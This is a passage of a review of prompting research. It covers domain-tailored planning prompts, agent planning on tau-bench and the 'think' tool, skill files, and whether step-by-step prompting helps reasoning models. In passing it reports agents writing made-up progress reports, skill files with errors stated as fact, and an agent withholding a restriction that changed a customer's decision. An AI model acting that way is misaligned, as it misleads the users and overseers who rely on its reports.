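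The models' own plans consistently improved the quality of the reasoning and did better than the experts' plan, which gave mixed results. This is more striking because the scoring should have favored a model that followed the experts' order. One of the two measures was how many details from the experts' analysis, about 43 per document, appeared in the model's response. None of the prompts was a bare "think step by step", but the standard prompt also asked for reasoning, so the models' own plans helped even compared with a prompt that asked for reasoning.

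A more elaborate legal prompt did beat generic step-by-step prompting. In *LEGO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model state the relevant provisions, then the facts, then a conclusion about each answer option. They added eleven instructions after experts studied the model's errors. One is not to treat a fact as grounds for invalidating a contract when a clause provides that the contract "shall not be held invalid solely because" of that fact.

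LEGO also supplies the text of the law. Legal experts spent seven months mapping how the articles of the Chinese Civil Code relate to one another, and the system uses this map to select articles for each question. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it chose every correct option and no wrong one on 40.53% of the civil-law questions from China's national judicial exam. It scored higher than both "Let's think step by step" and an IRAC prompt. Chen and colleagues report that each of LEGO's two parts was useful on its own, but the overall score reflects both together, including the advantage of having the right article, which no order of steps can provide.

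Steging and colleagues tested five additions to a prompt: legal guidelines, a worked example, dictionary definitions, a formal representation of the law, and IRAC-style steps. Smaller models improved on average as more were added, but for any given model and type of question, using only some of them worked best. Users would therefore have to test which additions suit their model and task.

Comparisons in law can also be hard to interpret because researchers use "chain of thought" to mean different things. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) uses a chain-of-thought prompt that tells the model to identify the key legal concepts, relate them to the question and consider the relevant principles before answering. Comparing this short planning instruction for law with direct answering measures the combined effect of the plan and the written steps.

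### Planning a program

Programs consist of sequences of steps, conditional branches and loops. In *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) had models plan in these terms before writing code. The model first stated the program's input and output and sketched a solution with explicit loops and branches. The researchers then prompted it again to check the sketch and turn it into code.

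Ordinary sentences can leave a plan's structure unclear. Suppose a plan for finding the largest row total in a table lists these steps: "go through the rows", "set the sum to zero", "go through the numbers", "add the number to the sum", "update the largest total". A reader can't tell whether to do the last step after every number or after every row. Indenting the steps under each loop shows which is meant.

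Li and colleagues compared their method with a generic form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples had steps written as ordinary sentences. They didn't test the zero-shot phrase "Let's think step by step". Every prompt with examples had three, based on the same problems. The table shows how often a program written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) passed all the tests for its problem. The problems in HumanEval and MBPP are in Python, and those in MBCPP are in C++.

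| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | MBCPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 49.7% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Examples with code only | 52.5% | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Steps in ordinary sentences | 53.3% | 41.8% | 53.5% |
| Detailed pseudocode | 55.2% | 43.3% | 54.3% |
| Structured steps without loops and branches | 55.7% | 43.4% | 54.8% |
| Structured steps | 60.6% | 47.0% | 57.1% |

Structured steps beat ordinary ones by 7.4 points on HumanEval, 5.2 on MBPP and 3.6 on MBCPP. The abstract's figure of "up to 13.79%" is a relative improvement. Codex, the second model, gained between 2.6 and 6.0 points. The advantage on HumanEval stayed above seven points whether a doctoral student, a product manager or a developer wrote the examples.

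Part of the structured method's advantage may come from its setup. The method used two prompts, including the request to check the plan. It also sampled its plans at random but always picked the most probable code for each plan, while the other methods sampled their code at random, which can introduce mistakes. The version without loops and branches appears to share this setup, so it is a better comparison. Loops and branches added 5.0, 3.6 and 2.3 points over that version.

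The result for pseudocode, which resembles program code but isn't in any particular language, shows that a more detailed plan isn't always better. Li and colleagues think a model does better when it first chooses the general approach and leaves the details for the code.

These gains may not apply to newer models. When Zi tested a later model, more detailed descriptions helped with specialized parallel programs but not with HumanEval, so repeating the experiment on such programs would be more informative.

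### Differences between the fields

The following table shows how many points the tailored prompts gained or lost against the generic prompt in the main comparison from each field:

| Comparison | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: full prompt against generic steps, nine models | −5.8 | +12.0 |
| Medicine: four clinical prompts, GPT-3.5 | −8.9 | +1.7 |
| Medicine: four clinical prompts, GPT-4 | −3.4 | +2.2 |
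| Law: nine legal schemes, two exams | −7.3 | +7.4 |
| Programming: structured steps, two models and three benchmarks | +2.6 | +7.4 |

Results were probably better in programming because the model can use each part of the plan directly, as when a loop in the plan becomes a loop in the program. The diagrams and the legal schemes mostly name general stages of professional work, such as assessing risk or stating the rule, and leave the model to decide what to do at each one. The eleven instructions in LEGO are closer to the programming case because they address specific mistakes that experts had seen the model make.

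The models, baselines and types of question also differ between fields, so the table can't show that programming suits planning instructions better than medicine does. Almost all the models are small or date from 2023 or earlier.

### Reasoning that experts can check

A tailored prompt can be worth using even if it doesn't raise accuracy. A doctor who reads a list of possible illnesses can notice that one is missing, and a lawyer can check whether the model applied the right article. Nitarach and colleagues report that their prompt made the reasoning clearer on a three-point scale. With structured steps, a programmer can correct the plan before the model writes any code. Ten developers rated programs from structured steps 1.87 out of 2 for ease of maintenance, compared with 1.62 for programs from ordinary steps.

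Savage and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's clinical explanations and found false logic in 65% of those that led to a wrong diagnosis and 18% of those that led to a right one. If these rates hold and 78% of all diagnoses are right, an answer with a logical error in its explanation is wrong about half the time, and an answer without one is wrong about 11% of the time. Checking the explanation would help a doctor decide which answers to examine more closely, but it would miss about a third of the wrong answers. Savage and colleagues didn't do the same count for the generic prompt, so this benefit may not be specific to the clinical format.

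A professional-looking explanation can also give false confidence. Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Domaino1s*, trained a model to predict stock prices in steps that include a company's history, its valuation and the mood of investors. In one example, Apple's shares had fallen by more than 5% after a bank downgraded the stock. The model's output described the bad news at length, rated the overall outlook as positive, and correctly predicted that the price would rise the next day. An analyst could check each fact in that explanation and still not know whether the prediction was more than luck.

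## What do planning instructions do for agents that act over many steps?

Planning instructions have helped agents most when they showed the model how to apply the rules of a particular job. In a 2025 experiment on airline customer service, giving the model a tool for writing down its thoughts raised its success rate by 7 percentage points, and adding airline-specific advice on what to think about raised it by another 18. Forcing other models to think before every step lowered their scores more often than it raised them. Longer instruction files for agents have produced both large gains and clear losses.

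An agent gets much of its information while it works. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) describe a customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow it to change. But the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, so the agent can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Before the lookup, the agent would have planned to change the flight.

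The agent must also check the rules before each action, because it may be unable to reverse a mistake. In another example, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the first item alone, so the customer could no longer exchange the second.

### Alternating thoughts and actions

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had PaLM mix written thoughts with its actions so that it could revise its plan after reading each result. They compared this with prompts that used the same worked examples but left out the thoughts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, PaLM succeeded in 71% of games with thoughts and 45% without, using the best of six sets of examples for each, and the average with thoughts was 57%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%. *On the Brittle Foundations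 of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could lower performance.

### τ-bench and the pass^k score

The airline and shop examples come from τ-bench, a benchmark with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model simulates the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

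The score, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, three independent attempts all succeed 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. This matters in customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly for every customer.

To estimate the score, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate:

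pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With four successes in five attempts, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 40%. (If the true chance of success is 80%, such estimates average 51% over many sets of five attempts.)

GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had a 61.2% chance of solving every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been more reliable on some tasks than others.

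The airline rules are harder than the retail rules. For instance, the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership tier and the cabin. When Yao, Shinn and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where common sense often leads to the right action.

They also tried giving agents a function for writing down thoughts, but it didn't improve the scores of the 2024 models. They suspected that most of these models had no training in that kind of reasoning.

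### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic reported better results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a "think" tool. The tool adds a piece of text to the agent's log without retrieving information or changing the database. It lets the model stop and reason partway through a response, after a result has arrived, whereas Claude's extended thinking mode produces reasoning before the response begins.

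Anthropic compared four conditions on the airline tasks:

| Condition | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| "Think" tool alone | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| "Think" tool with airline prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |

The text and table in Anthropic's post give different pass^1 scores. The text reports 0.570 for the tool with the airline prompt and 0.370 for the baseline, a gain of 20 percentage points, while the table shows a gain of 25. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the tool with the airline prompt scores far above the baseline in both.

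In the table, the tool alone added 7 points to pass^1 and nothing to pass^5. Adding the airline prompt raised pass^1 by a further 18 points and pass^5 by 24. That brought pass^5 to 0.340, or 17 of the 50 tasks, compared with 5 for the tool alone. The tool therefore did little for the agent's reliability without guidance on what to think about.

The airline prompt told the model to use the tool after receiving results, before it acted or replied. The model was supposed to list the rules that applied to the request, check that it had all the information it needed, confirm that the planned action followed the policy, and look for errors in the results.

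Two examples showed what such notes might contain. For a cancellation, the model should check whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours and, if not, look at the ticket class and insurance. It should also check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The other example was a booking for three economy passengers with two bags each. A regular member gets one free bag per passenger and pays $150 for the other three, while a silver or gold member pays nothing. The notes also covered which payment methods the customer could combine, and the last step was to get the customer's explicit confirmation.

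The policy in τ-bench already covers baggage and payment, so the prompt probably helped mainly by showing the model when and how to apply rules it already had. But the prompt combined a checklist with worked examples, and Anthropic didn't test the two separately. It also didn't test the airline prompt without the tool or with extended thinking, so the tool may not have been necessary. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the examples, which matters if they resemble the test tasks.

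The benchmark also adds some uncertainty. According to *Benchmark*, a page of Princeton's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The faults affected all four conditions, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they make its exact size less meaningful. The surrounding software can also matter a lot. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.0% on 50 airline tasks with a general-purpose agent program, almost as high as Anthropic's best result. With a high reasoning setting, the score was 44.0%.

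### Where the tool helped less

On the retail tasks, the tool alone reached a pass^1 of 0.812, compared with 0.783 for the baseline and 0.770 for extended thinking. Anthropic reported no prompt for the retail tasks, and attributed the tool's good result without one to the simpler retail policy. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly when the retail policy was removed, which supports this explanation.

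Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. This improved performance by 1.6% on average, based on 30 samples with the tool and 144 without. The tool's description suggested brainstorming several ways to fix a bug and judging which would be simplest and most effective, so this small gain reflects some advice about programming as well as the space to think.

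Anthropic found no benefit from its "think" tool when the agent needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or when it had few rules to follow. The company later added a note to its post recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because extended thinking had improved.

An agent that reasons before each response may do worse if the software then deletes that reasoning. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) tested this on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with tasks in which the customer can also use tools (Barres and Dong, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). Scores were 3 to 5 points lower when the software discarded all previous reasoning than when it kept the reasoning written since the customer's latest message. Without its earlier reasoning, an agent that has already worked out which rule applies may have to do so again after the next tool call.

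Newer models also leave less room for improvement on airline tasks. GPT-5.1 had the highest airline score, 80.0%, in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results for November 20, 2026.

### When agents think but don't tell the customer

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, required five models to use a "think" tool before every step. They tested the models on the two parts of τ-bench and on a set of phone tasks. Single-attempt success fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task set. The pass^1 scores on τ-bench were:

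| Model | Retail, no tool | Retail, forced thinking | Airline, no tool | Airline, forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 59.7% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% | 69.6% | 50.7% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% | 66.7% | 45.3% | 40.7% |

These results show that a thinking step doesn't help every agent. They don't contradict Anthropic's results, since none of the models was Claude and Anthropic let the model decide when to use the tool.

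One reason is that the customer can't read the thoughts. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the tool, GPT-4o explained that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. With forced thinking, it didn't mention this restriction and asked why the customer wanted to cancel, and the customer agreed to cancel.

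Li, Oh and colleagues then added an instruction to tell the customer about relevant facts, restrictions, options and consequences before asking for a decision. Over both task sets, this raised GPT-4o's score with forced thinking from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Both models still scored lower than they had with no tool and no added instruction (57.8% and 64.7%).

Without forced thinking, the instruction raised GPT-4o's score to 60.6%, and a general prompt to reason about the conversation and plan the next move raised it to 60.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1's score barely changed with either. The advice about what to tell the customer therefore had no clear advantage over the general planning prompt unless the agent also had to use the tool.

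The missing information explains only some of the failures. When the researchers put it back into failed conversations, the agent's first change to the database became correct in 11.7% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they only made the agent's message longer. The share of conversations that ended successfully was almost the same, at 20.3% with the information and 19.0% with the longer message.

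### Planning in software projects

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that a planning instruction raised the model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by 4%. The instruction told GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, to plan before every tool call and reflect on the results, instead of making one call after another without writing anything in between. The same instruction would suit almost any agent, so the gain is evidence for generic planning.

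The planning instruction and two other reminders, which told the model to continue until it had solved the problem and to look things up instead of guessing, together raised OpenAI's internal score by close to 20%. Most of that gain probably came from the other two reminders. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the original score.

The prompt behind OpenAI's best result also contained a procedure for fixing software: understand the problem, investigate the code, plan the fix, make small changes, debug, test, repeat until the tests pass, and review the result. OpenAI gives no score for the same prompt without this procedure, so its contribution is unknown. The effect of such advice can also depend on the model. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes a short prompt about checking solutions thoroughly, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 on SWE-bench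 Verified but which did not benefit the earlier model o3.

Many developers keep standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which describes a project and its conventions. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that such files, whether written by developers or by language models, did not generally raise success rates and increased costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions well, but overviews of the project didn't help them. Gloaguen considers the files useful for specifying unusual coding practices, which an agent couldn't guess.

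### Skill files and playbooks

A skill is a folder for one kind of task that contains a file of written instructions and may also include scripts, templates, reference documents and worked examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

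| Field | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
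| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialized procedures that are rare in training data. They required the skills to cover a class of problems and rejected any that revealed the solution to a test task. They also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain probably overstates how much skills would help on other tasks.

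The gain also doesn't measure the value of planning alone, because on the ten tasks that improved most, the useful content in the skills included ready-made scripts, advice about data sources and exact file formats. The researchers didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length or with a generic request to plan.

Compact and standard-length skills helped more than longer ones. Gains were 19.0 points for compact skills, 21.5 for standard-length skills, 14.5 for detailed skills and 0.7 for comprehensive documentation. Each task had its own skills, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this pattern.

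Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a procedure more elaborate than the task needed or replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used. Applying a payment-by-payment procedure to a 30-year bond carries the same risk. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend that skills specify when their procedure applies and include a simpler alternative.

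Agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with none. Pass rates fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written, and sometimes the files contained errors stated as fact. In the Chinese insider-trading cases, by contrast, models did better with their own plans than with the experts' plan. A plan for a single case may be easier to get right than instructions that an agent has to store, find and apply later.

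Self-written playbooks, which collect lessons from an agent's earlier attempts, can hurt performance even more. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop fell from 43.8% to 24.3% when it used its whole playbook. With thinking turned on, the rate fell from 46.3% to 26.4%. When the model used only entries selected by their measured effect on success, the rates were 43.7% without thinking and 39.6% with it, still no higher than with no playbook.

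An agent must also choose the right skill. It usually sees short descriptions first and opens a full file only if the skill seems relevant. Li, Liu and colleagues found that agents usually managed this when each task came with its own skills. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested eight leading models with 79 skills. None was reliable at all three parts of the job: opening the right skill, following it, and leaving it alone when it didn't apply. Their main weakness in this test was finding the right material.

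*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit of skills shrank as conditions became more realistic, until agents did little better than without them. Adapting the retrieved skills to each task recovered much of the loss if the collection contained relevant ones. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that comes with no skills.

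## Does telling a reasoning model how to think still help?

Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" changes its accuracy very little, because the model has already learned to write steps. In a 2025 test, the phrase raised two models' average scores by about three percentage points, lowered another's by about as much, and made the answers slower. There is no good evidence that prescribing a method helps the newest models on most tasks. It still helps to give a model the facts, limits and goals it can't work out for itself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still ask developers to do so.

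### How the request moved into the model

Reinforcement learning now teaches reasoning models to write useful steps without being told to "think step by step," because attempts with such steps end in a correct answer more often.

*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Galactica, a 2022 science model that wrote its working in a marked section of its output. OpenAI later trained o1-preview to spend more time thinking, but kept the reasoning private. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for placing its reasoning between two markers, where anyone can read it.

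Users can now control the amount of reasoning with a setting outside the prompt, usually called effort. On older models, this sets a token budget. For Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, translates low effort into 4,096 tokens of reasoning, medium into 10,000 and high into 16,000. Newer models adjust the amount to the question. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, thinks on most requests that benefit from it at high effort, and has no limit on how long it thinks at maximum effort. OpenAI offers similar levels, but not every model supports all of them.

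On some models, users can no longer turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting, and Anthropic keeps thinking on at every effort level for Claude Fable 5.2. Experiments on these models therefore can't use direct answering, the usual baseline since 2022.

More reasoning doesn't always produce better answers. Iacobacci and colleagues made small models reason for a minimum number of tokens by inserting the word "Wait" whenever they stopped too early. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 23% without thinking, 47% with 2,000 tokens, 73% with 20,000 and 67% with 24,000, a final drop of only two problems. It reached 80% when the researchers split the 24,000 tokens equally among four calls, three to attempt the problem and one to combine the results.

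The effort setting also can't make up for every weakness. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends higher effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests. If the model had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed, the guide recommends a more capable one.

### "Think step by step" on reasoning models

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the generic phrase on three reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and five non-reasoning models. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

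"Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of two reasoning models, o3-mini by 2.9 percentage points and o4-mini by 3.1, but lowered that of a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 3.3. It also made their answers take 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds. Non-reasoning models gained more, with increases of 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though GPT-4o mini's 4.4-point gain could be due to chance.

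The researchers also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. By this stricter measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1 points, or 26 of the 198 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model, lost 17.2 points, or 34 questions, even though the phrase generally raised the ordinary models' average accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points.

Even rare mistakes can sharply lower the strict score, as with the pass^k score for agents, so it can fall while the average rises. If the phrase lowers a model's accuracy on an easy question from 100% to 98%, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row falls to about 60%. A hard question that improves from 20% to 60% raises the average but adds almost nothing to the strict score.

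The researchers compared the phrase with an instruction to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", which few people would give a reasoning model. This baseline favored the phrase, but the phrase still added only about three points at best. The researchers also gave the ordinary models the question with no added instruction, and many wrote out some reasoning anyway. Meincke and colleagues conclude that asking these models for chain of thought made little difference.

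### When worked examples get in the way

Step-by-step examples written by people can be worse than no prompt at all for a model that already writes good steps. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on GSM8K. Mathstral is trained for multi-step mathematics. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models, and Qwen2.5 is the better of the two at reasoning. For prompts with examples, the table gives the best result from several versions with 1 to 16 examples.

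| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Human-written examples | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Compared with the question alone, human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points and Qwen's by one, but raised Llama's by 13. (Pushkin and colleagues give Qwen's best score with human-written examples as 83.4% in their text but 87.6% in their table.) The generic phrase still helped all three models, by 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen and 14.1 for Llama.

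Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model toward writing out steps, but they also make it adapt to their style and answer format, and may draw it into the content of unrelated problems. A model that already writes out steps on its own doesn't need the guidance, so the examples only distract it.

Llama still needed the guidance. In one problem, a liter spills from 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is mixed with 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The remaining 9 liters of orange drink contain 6 liters of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the mixture contains 15 liters of water. Given only the question, Mathstral worked through these steps in order. Llama first answered 16, then calculated the correct 15, then subtracted the spilled liter a second time and returned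 to 16. Asking it to reason first would have discouraged it from answering before it did the calculation.

The results with self-written examples suggest that style matters. Both sets of examples used problems from GSM8K's training set, yet Mathstral scored 11 points higher with its own solutions than with the human ones. However, the researchers kept only problems that the model had solved correctly, so the sets also differed in content. The human solutions may also have led Mathstral to write shorter reasoning, which would be a different problem from distraction.

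These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering. Pushkin and colleagues expect that better models will eventually do best without even the generic phrase, but their results don't show this yet. They tested the models on only one benchmark and didn't test planning instructions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude models up to Fable 5.1, recommends general instructions over prescribed steps. It suggests that "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a handwritten plan, because "Claude's reasoning frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe." It presents manual chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback when thinking is off, and still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters.

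Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that skill files written for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" and can lower output quality. A prompt that once improved answers by having the model show its work may also stop Fable 5 from answering, because telling it to repeat or explain its internal reasoning in its response can trigger a refusal, which may send the request to an older model.

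In *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI similarly tells developers to avoid step-by-step guidance about the process unless the exact path matters. It explains that older prompts often specified too much because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the same text can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI also warns that higher effort can lead to overthinking and needless searching when instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point.

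OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts (the standing instructions that an application sends with every request) improved the model's scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal tests on coding agents. They also reduced total tokens by 41% to 66%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, then repeating the same tests.

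Anthropic made a larger cut, removing more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. In an example from Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, which was wrong for some users and for very complex code. The new prompt tells it to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code.

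Adapting to newer models can involve more than shortening prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than earlier models did, but is also more sensitive to the contents of skill files and AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may make it stop work early, so OpenAI recommends checking these files for instructions that could affect the model's behavior.

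### Requirements and methods

Both companies recommend telling the model what the user wants. OpenAI still advises giving GPT-5.6 domain context, hard constraints, success criteria and a clear statement of which actions need approval. Anthropic recommends explaining the purpose of a request to Fable 5 and setting limits on what it may do. Anthropic also considers skills most useful when they contain knowledge or preferences specific to a person, team or product.

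A prompt can set requirements for a good answer or prescribe a method for producing it. In a customer-service example for GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends requiring the model to decide based on the available policy and account data, complete any allowed action before replying, and ask the customer if information is missing. OpenAI discourages telling the model to inspect one thing, then another, compare every field, think through all possible exceptions and only then choose a tool.

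For the bond problem, the difference might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain context | "This bond pays half its coupon every six months." |
| Success criterion | "Give the price to two decimal places." |
| Constraint | "If the payment schedule is missing, ask for it." |
| Method | "Discount each payment separately, then add the results." |
| Method that is also a requirement | "List every discounted payment, because an auditor will check them." |

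The first three lines give the model information it can't get by reasoning harder. The fourth is unnecessary for a model that knows how to price bonds, and it rules out the shorter formula for a 30-year bond. The fifth asks for the same method, but the user needs the list itself, so the formula can't replace it. Many professional procedures are requirements like this one. A bank may have to check a customer's identity before it discusses an account, even if another order would be quicker.

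Prescribing a step can also help when a model makes a known mistake. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against tool results. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports. The instruction specifies one check and leaves the rest of the work to the model. The airline advice for the "think" tool was similar in that it specified which rules Claude should check before acting.

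An instruction that helps one model can be wasteful for another. Anthropic recommends asking most current models to verify their work, but advises removing that request for Opus 5, which already checks its work well and may check too much if told to. Anthropic's advice on examples depends on what the examples are for. *Prompting best practices* recommends a few good examples to improve accuracy and consistency, while the 2026 post on context engineering warns that examples of tool use can keep newer models from exploring other ways to use the tool.

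### How strong is the evidence?

The companies know their models well and can run tests that outsiders can't, but their published results don't isolate the effect of removing a prescribed method. OpenAI's leaner prompts had fewer repeated instructions, fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, any of which could have raised the scores. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the 10% to 15% improvement is relative or in percentage points. Much of what Anthropic removed from Claude Code concerned comments, documents and tools rather than how to reason. Anthropic found no measurable loss, which shows only that the old text was unnecessary for the tasks it tested, not that it did harm.

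The earlier experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of giving a model a method lend some support to the companies' advice. An explicit algorithm did not help reasoning models with large puzzles, and the finance diagrams slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score in thinking mode. The skill files in SkillsBench raised pass rates, but they contained more than procedures.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared the generic phrase on GSM8K with a set of rules that limited the model to the numbers and relationships in the problem and excluded outside common sense. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-4o correctly answered 12 bags with the rules, but with the generic phrase it allowed for the absent guests twice and answered 9.

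GPT-4o scored 97% with the rules and 93% with the phrase, but GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% with the phrase. Khan attributes the reversal to the rules making GPT-5 read problems too literally. The evidence is weak because the GPT-4o result covers only 100 problems and Khan asked each question once. The GPT-5 version label is also dated ten months before OpenAI released the model, so it's unclear which model produced those answers.

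A generic reasoning prompt can still make a large difference to some recent models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that one raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level of a spatial reasoning test. But on the hardest-hit level, most openly available models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because they stopped answering in the required JSON format. Mistral 7B's share of valid answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The losses are therefore better evidence about the effect of combining reasoning with a strict answer format than about the quality of the reasoning.

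### A test of explicit steps in chemistry

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports the best independent test of a prescribed method on recent models. Agents had to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms a simulated chemical reaction followed. In each of up to five experiments, the agent set the starting amounts of the raw material, the product and the catalyst (a substance that speeds up the reaction). A program then scored how well each mechanism fitted all the data so far and gave the agent the scores.

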